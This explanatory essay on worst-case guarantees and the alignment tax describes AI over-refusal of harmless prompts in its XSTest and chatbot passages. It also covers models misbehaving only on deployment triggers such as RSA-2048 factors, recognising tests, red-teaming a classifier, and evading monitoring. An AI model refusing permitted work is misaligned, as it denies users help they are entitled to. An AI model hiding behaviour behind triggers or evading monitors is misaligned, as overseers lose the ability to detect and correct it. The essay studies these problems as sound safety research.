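A guardrail that must satisfy every plausible theory of harm also blocks many useful actions, so it matters whether alignment needs protection this strict. In 2018, Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), made the best-known argument that it does.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano observes that a system with good average performance can still behave catastrophically on rare inputs or when conditions change. If the system is weak, its developers notice the failure and retrain it. A powerful system might do irreversible damage before anyone can react, so a low failure rate isn't enough.

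Christiano's next premise is that developers can hold the system to a separate standard, acceptability, on every input. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful are both acceptable. The standard excludes what he calls malign failures, in which the system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. A system that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward would be good enough.

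The last premise is that developers can choose the standard so that meeting it makes training only a little harder. In the notation of the earlier sections, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\theta,x)=0\;\text{ for every }x\in X$$

where C is 1 if the model behaves unacceptably on input x and 0 otherwise, and X is the set of all inputs it might receive. Performance still counts on average, and only the constraint has to hold everywhere. The delivery firm faced a similar choice, and requiring a modest minimum score every day lowered its average far less than maximising the worst score.

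Because of this premise, the accuracy losses of image classifiers don't settle the question. A robust classifier has to give the right answer throughout the uncertainty set, whereas an acceptable system only has to avoid disaster. The catastrophes Christiano fears also require skill. An AI system would have to be very capable to hack its own data centre and feed false readings to the operators, and a system that capable should find it easy to refrain from doing so.

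The results for chatbots are less encouraging. A refusal is always acceptable in Christiano's sense, and adversarial training made several models refuse about half or more of the harmless prompts on XSTest. Those models had to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, which is harder than avoiding an act like hacking a data centre. The premise is therefore most plausible for a narrow standard that few ordinary tasks come close to violating.

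### When good averages are enough

In a later essay, Christiano described a setting in which developers don't need a worst-case guarantee. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over long periods counts. Developers can then keep retraining the system on the decisions it faces. When conditions change, the system performs badly for a while and then adapts.

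He defines success in this setting as keeping the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to the order of

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt T$$

Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T is the total number of decisions. Leaving out constants, if ρ is 1, k is 10 and T is a million, the limit on total loss is about 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. But if one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is so large that the system could do so without exceeding the limit. The limit has also been proved only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have, although Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

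*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on the same distinction. In debate training, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, which is meant to reward honest answers. The sketch concludes that this training might be enough where a few mistakes are tolerable and training continues during deployment, but that high-stakes settings need something more.

However, a system can be unsafe even when each of its decisions is low-stakes. Christiano points out that a society could deteriorate through thousands of small decisions that nobody understands. A worst-case guarantee against sudden disasters would not prevent this, because the fault lies in the objective rather than in rare departures from it.

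### Three techniques and their weak points

Christiano discusses adversarial training, verification and transparency for high-stakes settings. All three depend on an overseer that can recognise a catastrophic output. He hopes to make the overseer smarter than the model through amplification, in which many copies of an AI system work on each judgement.

Adversarial training has the same limit for catastrophes as it does for images, because an adversary may find no failures even when some exist. Christiano illustrates the problem with a search in which the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The 20th takes about 12 days and the 30th about 34 years. Meanwhile, the world is far more complex than any training process and keeps producing new situations. He proposes making the adversary's job easier, for example by giving it more information about the model.

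Verification would remove this doubt by proving that no input leads to a catastrophe. But the verifier needs an exact specification of what counts as a catastrophe, and nobody can write one for behaviour in the world at large. Christiano suggests using a slow, trusted model of the overseer's judgement as the specification and proving that a fast model always meets it. Critics reply that verifiers typically check against the specification an enormous number of times, which would take a great deal of computation if each check means running a slow model. Christiano answers that the amount of computation may be moderate if developers train the model to be easy to verify and the property holds by a wide margin. Certified training showed that small image networks can be trained to be easy to verify, though with a considerable loss of accuracy.

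Transparency means examining the model's internal computations. Christiano argues that a malign failure has to draw on the model's intelligence, and that training builds intelligence only in the parts of the network that do something useful during training. Those parts should therefore be active, and open to inspection, on ordinary training data. Transparency becomes less reliable if developers train against the failures they see, because after many rounds they may be left with the failures they can't understand. Christiano would treat a single potential catastrophe found by inspection as a near miss and a reason to rework the whole project.

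He doesn't think any of the three is sufficient alone, and he considers the difficulty of worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might be impossible. More capable models won't necessarily solve the problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that attacks defeat even superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, and suggests that worst-case robustness may keep lagging behind average performance.

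### Describing a dangerous input instead of producing it

An adversary may also know what would trigger a failure but be unable to build it. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes Christiano's example of a deceptive model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large published number. Nobody knows the factors, so no adversary can write such an input during training. If someone publishes them after deployment, the model can recognise them with a single multiplication.

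Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe a class of inputs, called a pseudo-input, such as "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger then penalises the model by

$$P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\;\times\;P\big(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\alpha(x)\big)$$

where α(x) means that a deployment input x fits the description. If one input in 10,000 fits and the model would misbehave on half of those, the penalty is 0.00005. The first factor keeps the adversary from winning with far-fetched situations. In the terms of robust optimization, the method gives up the requirement that every case in the set count equally, and weighs each case by how likely it is.

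An overseer has to estimate both probabilities without seeing any examples, so it must understand the model's internal workings better than the model does. Hubinger considers this the central difficulty. An overseer that starts out uncertain can easily withhold approval from a bad model. It is harder to make a good model transparent enough to be approved while keeping it competitive with opaque ones.

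A trigger could be as ordinary as a date, or it could be anything else that distinguishes deployment from training. One of Hubinger's examples is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. RSA-2048 is known to have factors, but when Hubinger wrote, nobody knew whether such a proof existed, so an adversary couldn't even show that a triggering input was possible.

If the model can't tell training from deployment, ordinary testing becomes much more informative. Suppose that it has behaved acceptably n times in training, that it will act m times in deployment, and that we initially consider every failure rate equally likely. The chance of at least one failure in deployment is then

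$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million training runs without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 10,000 uses and about 50% over a million. If only a second failure would be catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe over 10,000 uses is about 0.01%. Making a single failure survivable can therefore reduce the risk as much as a hundredfold increase in testing would. These estimates don't hold if the model recognises artificial inputs and behaves well only on those.

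### Redwood Research's injury filter

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, made an early attempt to reach very high reliability through adversarial training. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which had to avoid introducing an injury to any character. A second model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence for injury and rejected those that scored too high.

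The classifier first trained on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction. Paid contractors then wrote injurious snippets that it misclassified as safe, and GPT-3 paraphrased these. Finally, contractors attacked the classifier using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The three rounds added 18,910 training examples, which replaced an equal number of the original examples to keep the comparison fair.

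Ziegler and colleagues set the rejection threshold as low as they could without noticeably harming the stories. They rejected any sentence the classifier scored above roughly 0.2%, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. Even so, raters comparing filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered one 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

This supports Christiano's third premise, but the task was favourable. A story can continue in countless ways, so the generator could try again, whereas someone who asks a chatbot how to dress a wound needs that particular answer. Trying again also took computation, because the filter rejected 50% to 60% of the proposals and each accepted sentence therefore required 2 to 2.5 attempts on average. The team thought that a generator trained to avoid injuries would need the filter so rarely that the extra computation could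 drop to about 0.1%.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious test snippets missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Quality preference against unfiltered text | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Minutes to find a failure with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes to find a failure without it | 20 | 44 |

The filter alone provided most of the reliability on ordinary stories. About 2.4% of unfiltered sentences contained an injury. The team estimated that filtering reduced this to 0.003% with the original classifier and 0.002% with the final one, but the difference between the two was well within the margin of error. Even at the lower rate, 2,000 of every 100 million sentences would contain an injury.

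The experiment also shows that average performance is a poor guide to worst-case performance. Finding one failure of the original classifier by random sampling would have meant labelling about 30,000 sentences, for roughly \$10,000. A contractor using the tool needed 13 minutes to find one, for about \$8. Adversarial training doubled that time, which is an improvement, but a worst-case guarantee would require increasing it by many orders of magnitude.

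The Redwood team later judged its first announcement too positive. After publication, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. A model can treat artificial inputs differently in this way without being deceptive.

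The team didn't consider the result a clear failure of the method either. The classifier was small, the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, and the team updated the model only once while collecting attacks with the final tool. A model could also fail the task through ignorance, since it can't filter out an injury it doesn't understand, whereas Christiano's argument concerns disasters that only a competent model could cause. The team planned to continue with simpler tasks that a program can check.

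### From finding failures to estimating them

Much of the later work on adversarial training turned to chatbots and jailbreaks and used far stronger automated attacks. Latent adversarial training resembles Hubinger's proposal in that a perturbed activation can represent a situation nobody has written down. But the developer can't tell which situations a given perturbation radius covers.

ARC instead treats the frequency of catastrophic behaviour as a quantity to estimate, and plans to train a model until the estimate is acceptably small. Sampling seldom catches very rare events, so ARC's *Competing with sampling* aims for an algorithm that calculates the expected rate from a detailed explanation of the network's structure, without running the network on many examples.

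For networks in general, ARC hopes only to match the accuracy of sampling, but it expects to do much better on trained networks because explanations can use their structure. The result would be an estimate rather than a proof, and its usefulness depends on whether the estimator stays accurate while training pushes the estimate down. Reward models also have difficulty staying accurate under strong optimisation, and ARC wants the estimator to be adversarially robust so that it can avoid this problem.

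### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose verification on a much larger scale, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound a probability, for example by showing that an insulin controller lets a patient's glucose leave the safe range less than once in a million days.

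The world model serves as the uncertainty set. If the patient's body responds in a way the model doesn't allow for, the guarantee no longer applies. Including more possible responses in the model broadens the guarantee but leaves the controller fewer provably safe actions.

Critics doubt that the first two parts are achievable outside narrow domains. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to symbols and that strong guarantees about the physical world would need models and measurements far more detailed than anyone has. The old objection about specifications also applies, since "no serious harm to people" has no agreed mathematical definition. Supporters answer that nobody has to verify a general-purpose system directly. A powerful but untrusted AI could design a narrow controller together with a proof of its safety, and a small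 trusted program could check the proof.

Even if an AI can supply the proof, people still have to provide a world model and a specification they trust. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on all three parts through its Safeguarded AI programme, but existing guarantees cover much simpler systems. The specifications for certified image classifiers only require a label to stay the same, and the proof behind Bengio and colleagues' guardrail required a setting too cautious to be useful even in a simple game.

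### Arguing that a catastrophe is unlikely

AI developers currently rely on assurances weaker than a worst-case guarantee. *Safety Cases* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Six British industries already use this format. A safety case can combine test results, limits on what the system can do, and safeguards around it, and it doesn't have to show that the system behaves acceptably on every input.

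Anthropic has published several arguments of this kind. The *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to a security commentator's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

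Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, as in a model that waits for a trigger. The limitations Anthropic lists include that such context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than expected, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

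Layers like these can make a catastrophe improbable even if no single layer is reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned, a 10% chance of being able to do great harm if it is, and a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The combined risk is 0.1%. If the next model is capable enough to raise the 10% to 80%, the risk becomes 0.8%. It would probably rise further, because a more capable model is also better at evading safeguards.

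An outside review suggests that Anthropic's argument depends heavily on this capability layer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the review in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

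The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change. The reviewers accepted the conclusion about risk but rejected much of the support for it, which is possible only as long as limited capability is enough to support that conclusion.

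The capability argument may not hold for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR had much wider access to company data, covers the danger that AI systems speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer whose models become too capable for this argument doesn't necessarily need a proof for every input. It could make single failures survivable, which moves a system towards the low-stakes setting, or find much stronger evidence about how the model behaves when it isn't being tested. If it can do neither, Christiano's case for a worst-case guarantee applies in full.

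## How large the alignment tax is and why it is disputed

A developer who accepts Christiano's case still has to compete with others who may not. The size of the disadvantage depends on the alignment tax, and estimates of lost performance alone range from below zero (a gain) to half of a model's reasoning accuracy. The range is wide partly because researchers differ in what they compare aligned models with.

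### Which alternative to compare with

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the tax, in 2021. The broad definition, which the online forum LessWrong uses, includes developer time and computation as well as lost performance. Research on reasoning models usually counts only lost performance and often calls it the "safety tax". *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it in a way that amounts to

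$$\text{safety tax}=\max\{0,\;J(\theta_0)-J(\theta)\}$$

where J is the model's reasoning performance, θ₀ its parameters before safety training and θ its parameters afterwards.

Suppose a model scores 60 on a test, safety training raises this to 62, and spending the same money on capability training would have raised it to 66. The formula gives a tax of zero because it ignores improvements. A before-and-after comparison gives a tax of −2 points, which is a bonus. Compared with the model the developer could have built instead, the tax is 4 points.

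Researchers disagree about whether safety fine-tuning inevitably reduces a model's general performance, but some definitions of the safety tax already include that claim. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance".

### Leike's taxes and a common unit

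In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike measures lost performance by the extra computation needed to recover it. If the aligned model needs T% more computation when answering questions to match the unaligned model's performance, the tax is T%.

Always needing the better of two answers is thus a 100% tax. For a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike gives a tax of 40%. By his own definition it should be 30%, because the model would have written one of the four answers anyway:

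$$0.9\times1+0.1\times4=1.3$$

A loss in percentage points can look different in this unit. Suppose that the unaligned model solves 60% of a set of programming tasks, the aligned one solves 50%, and a program can check the answers. If half of retries succeed, the aligned model can catch up by retrying 40% of its failures. Those retries add 20% to the number of attempts, so the 10-point loss is a 20% tax.

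The conversion doesn't work for over-refusal. If a model refuses a harmless request every time, no number of attempts will produce the answer, so no finite tax makes up for the loss.

Leike's figures for his other two taxes, development effort and time to deployment, come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guesses that it cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of this effort doesn't depend on the model's size, so it would be a smaller share of a larger model's cost. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions took about nine months, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model within three. Leike warns against assuming this trend will continue, since models that do work people struggle to evaluate will need new training methods.

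### The first measurements

While training the first version of InstructGPT, OpenAI saw scores fall on some question-answering and translation benchmarks. Mixing some of the pretraining text into the fine-tuning data reversed most of the decline.

Also in 2022, researchers at Anthropic found that the tax depended on model size. After RLHF, their small models did worse on a wide range of benchmarks, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. This suggested that the tax was limited to small models, but later results for reasoning models were less encouraging.

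### Safety training for reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of harmful questions for five passes. They compared DirectRefusal, a set of examples in which every answer has the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, with SafeChain, a set whose answers contain long reasoning.

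The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

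DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by 30.9 points and left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training. The drop mostly reflects a crude training recipe. Five passes over identical short thoughts probably taught the model to stop thinking at length about anything, and the fine-tuning contained no mathematics or science problems that might have preserved the skill, as pretraining text did for InstructGPT.

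Safety training with SafeChain lowered the model's score by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as it had before reasoning training. Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

Their results for two other models show no consistent relationship between gains in safety and losses in accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by about 15 points in both. SafeChain lowered it by 1.0 point in a model from DeepSeek, a difference of two questions, and cut harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. In the other model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

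More careful methods lose much less. Training on AdvChain's examples of self-correcting reasoning changed two models' mathematics and coding scores by at most two points. Another approach restricts safety training to changes that don't affect the model's representation of other skills. Its reported losses are below 1% on most benchmarks, but larger on some in mathematics and coding. The 2025 survey notes that a slight loss remains even with methods designed to remove it.

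### Overconfidence after training

Accuracy can also stay the same while a model becomes less reliable in other ways. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so 0 is perfect.

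They compared the pretrained and fully trained versions of seven open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Four of them:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

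Accuracy changed by less than 2 points in each of these models, but calibration error rose at least fivefold. If Gemma-3-27B is overconfident at every level, a calibration error of 0.48 at 47.8% accuracy means its average confidence is about 96%. On GPQA, average confidence in the Gemma models rose from around 40% to over 90%.

The remedy is to average the two versions' parameters. In its simplest form, the merged model is

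$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

The main experiments use a variant that interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. Merging needs no further training, and λ = 0.5 worked well across benchmarks. For the two largest Gemma models, the best merged model was over 4 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro than the fully trained one. With λ = 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.0% on GPQA, compared with 31.5% before training and 29.1% after it, and its calibration error was 0.065 instead of 0.320.

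However, merging brings back parameters from a model without safety training. As the mixture moved towards the pretrained version, toxicity rose and the ability to follow instructions fell. Some of the recovered calibration therefore comes from undoing part of the alignment. The comparison also covers everything developers do after pretraining, including training for capability, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence comes from safety training.

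### When a trade-off has to exist

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, tries to derive the tax from geometry. The theory assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in the space of a model's internal activations. Training shifts the activations by a vector δ, whose length is at most B. With v as the safety direction and c as the direction of one capability, the gains are

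$$\Delta_S=\langle v,\delta\rangle,\qquad \Delta_C=\langle c,\delta\rangle$$

The largest safety gain for a given change in capability depends on the angle α between the two directions:

$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

If B = 1 and α = 120°, pushing straight towards safety gains 1 unit of safety and loses half a unit of capability. Holding capability fixed still gains sin 120°, or about 0.87 units of safety. In this example, giving up about 13% of the safety gain avoids the whole capability loss.

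Young defines the tax rate for one capability as the square of cos α, which is 0.25 here. The rate is also 0.25 at an angle of 60°, where moving one unit directly towards safety raises capability by half a unit. Squaring removes the sign, so the rate doesn't show whether capability falls or rises. The paper also describes an angle of 0° as an unavoidable trade-off, although its formula then gives equal gains in safety and capability. The trade-off is unavoidable at 180°, where every gain in safety brings an equal loss of capability.

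The most useful part of the theory separates overlap that larger models can remove from overlap that they can't. For random directions, the total tax rate is roughly

$$\tau\approx\tau_0+\frac{m'}{d}$$

where d is the number of dimensions, m′ is the number of capabilities that have nothing to do with safety, and τ₀ comes from capabilities that really do overlap with it. With 4,096 dimensions and 41 unrelated capabilities, the accidental part is about 1%, and doubling the dimensions halves it. An example of real overlap is persuasive writing, which draws on much the same skills as manipulation.

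This would fit Anthropic's finding that only the small models lost performance. Young proposes measuring whether each task's tax shrinks or levels off as models grow, but reports no such measurements. The formula also describes the best possible training, and DirectRefusal shows how far actual training can fall short of that.

### Whether the tax can be negative

Some alignment researchers argue that the tax can be negative, because the training that makes a model behave well also makes it useful. A pretrained model continues text, and getting it to answer a question takes some skill. Leike reports that people on average clearly preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. If a safety method improved capability this much, competition would push developers to adopt it.

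Critics reply that this comparison combines two kinds of training. Helpfulness training makes a model more useful, but the model becomes less useful to people whose requests it has been trained to refuse. A developer could train a model to be helpful without training it to refuse. Leike acknowledges that the preference figure excludes the effect of content restrictions.

Running safety checks while a model is in use also takes computation, however well the checks work. The extra computation for Anthropic's original safeguard classifiers, for example, is a 23.7% tax in Leike's unit. Later versions need much less extra computation, but the amount can't fall below zero.

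*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) isolates the effect of refusals by comparing four large open models with copies whose refusal mechanism the researchers removed. This is a better test of the critics' claim than a comparison with a pretrained model, because both versions have learned to be helpful. But it doesn't measure the effects of other parts of a model's alignment.

Critics also point out that a more useful chatbot doesn't make the larger problem easier. Even if every alignment method so far has improved the product, the safest powerful AI system anyone could build may still take much longer to develop than the dangerous one that could be built soonest. The evidence supports a negative alignment tax for instruction-following as a whole, and a small positive tax for the refusals and checks that come with it.

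### How much tax competitors will pay

According to the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano distinguishes between reducing the tax and getting developers to accept it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) proposes reducing it by adding synthetic text to the data that a model learns from in pretraining. The method needs no new algorithm and has only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods that are simple and sacrifice little capability.

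Developers are less willing to accept an alignment tax when they compete. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose safety restrictions also blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and became more widely used, although he notes that the products differed in other ways.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the pace of development. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed down. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing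 automated AI research.

A rule that binds every developer removes most of the competitive disadvantage of an alignment tax, because customers can't move to a rival that avoids it. Competition also matters less for AI systems that do alignment research, since they don't have to win customers. Leike imagines that this research would need computation worth 1% of the cost of developing a new model. Even a 1,000% tax would raise that only to 11%, so a method far too expensive for a commercial chatbot might be affordable for this research.

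### Six weeks for the company, days for the world

Alignment work can delay a model's development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November 30, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, which he runs, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. He calls this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

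Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Both are time-to-deployment taxes in Leike's sense. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, which is a development tax.

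Outsiders can't easily judge how much Anthropic loses from the pretraining delay. Part of that loss comes from protecting against theft, which Anthropic would need to do even if alignment were easy. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might be using its computers for another stage of training in the meantime, in which case it loses less than six weeks of work. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which is some evidence against the view that investors punish any delay. However, one morning's trading doesn't show whether customers will wait.

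The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Six weeks of work on alignment and security may also make the next model safer, whenever it arrives. That is the delay's main purpose, and the estimate doesn't measure it.

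Waiting before using a new model for AI research would allow more time. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay can exceed the wait because each new model speeds up work on the next, so the lost time accumulates. Even 126 days is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

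### What these figures leave out

Nearly all of the performance figures measure average behaviour. Huang and colleagues asked their harmful questions plainly, and the DirectRefusal model answered 0.8% of them harmfully. That result is little evidence of how the model would handle an attacker who keeps rewording a request until something works. In the tests of adversarial training described earlier, two chatbots with ordinary safety training failed on every harmful behaviour once the researchers could choose among several attacks.

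The tax on a system with a worst-case guarantee therefore has two parts:

$$\text{total}=(\text{unaligned}-\text{ordinary safety training})+(\text{ordinary safety training}-\text{guarantee})$$

where each term is a system's performance. The benchmark studies in this section measure the first bracket, which careful training can keep to a point or two. For the second, the nearest evidence is the same two chatbots. The most protective method lowered the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts they answered by 36 and 53 points, and still provided only tested robustness.

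Those prompts are much more likely to trigger refusals than ordinary requests, so the two brackets aren't on the same scale. But requiring protection against every attack can't raise the best achievable average performance, and Young also expects the tax for adversarial safety to exceed the average-case tax. The theory uses a single average shift in the activations, whereas an attacker can search for inputs where the shift is smallest or points the wrong way.

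Anthropic's pause on general releases may be the closest thing to a market price for the second bracket. Misuse classifiers have to withstand people who search for their weak points, and Amodei writes that they "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Until they meet that standard, the company forgoes whatever it would earn by releasing those models.
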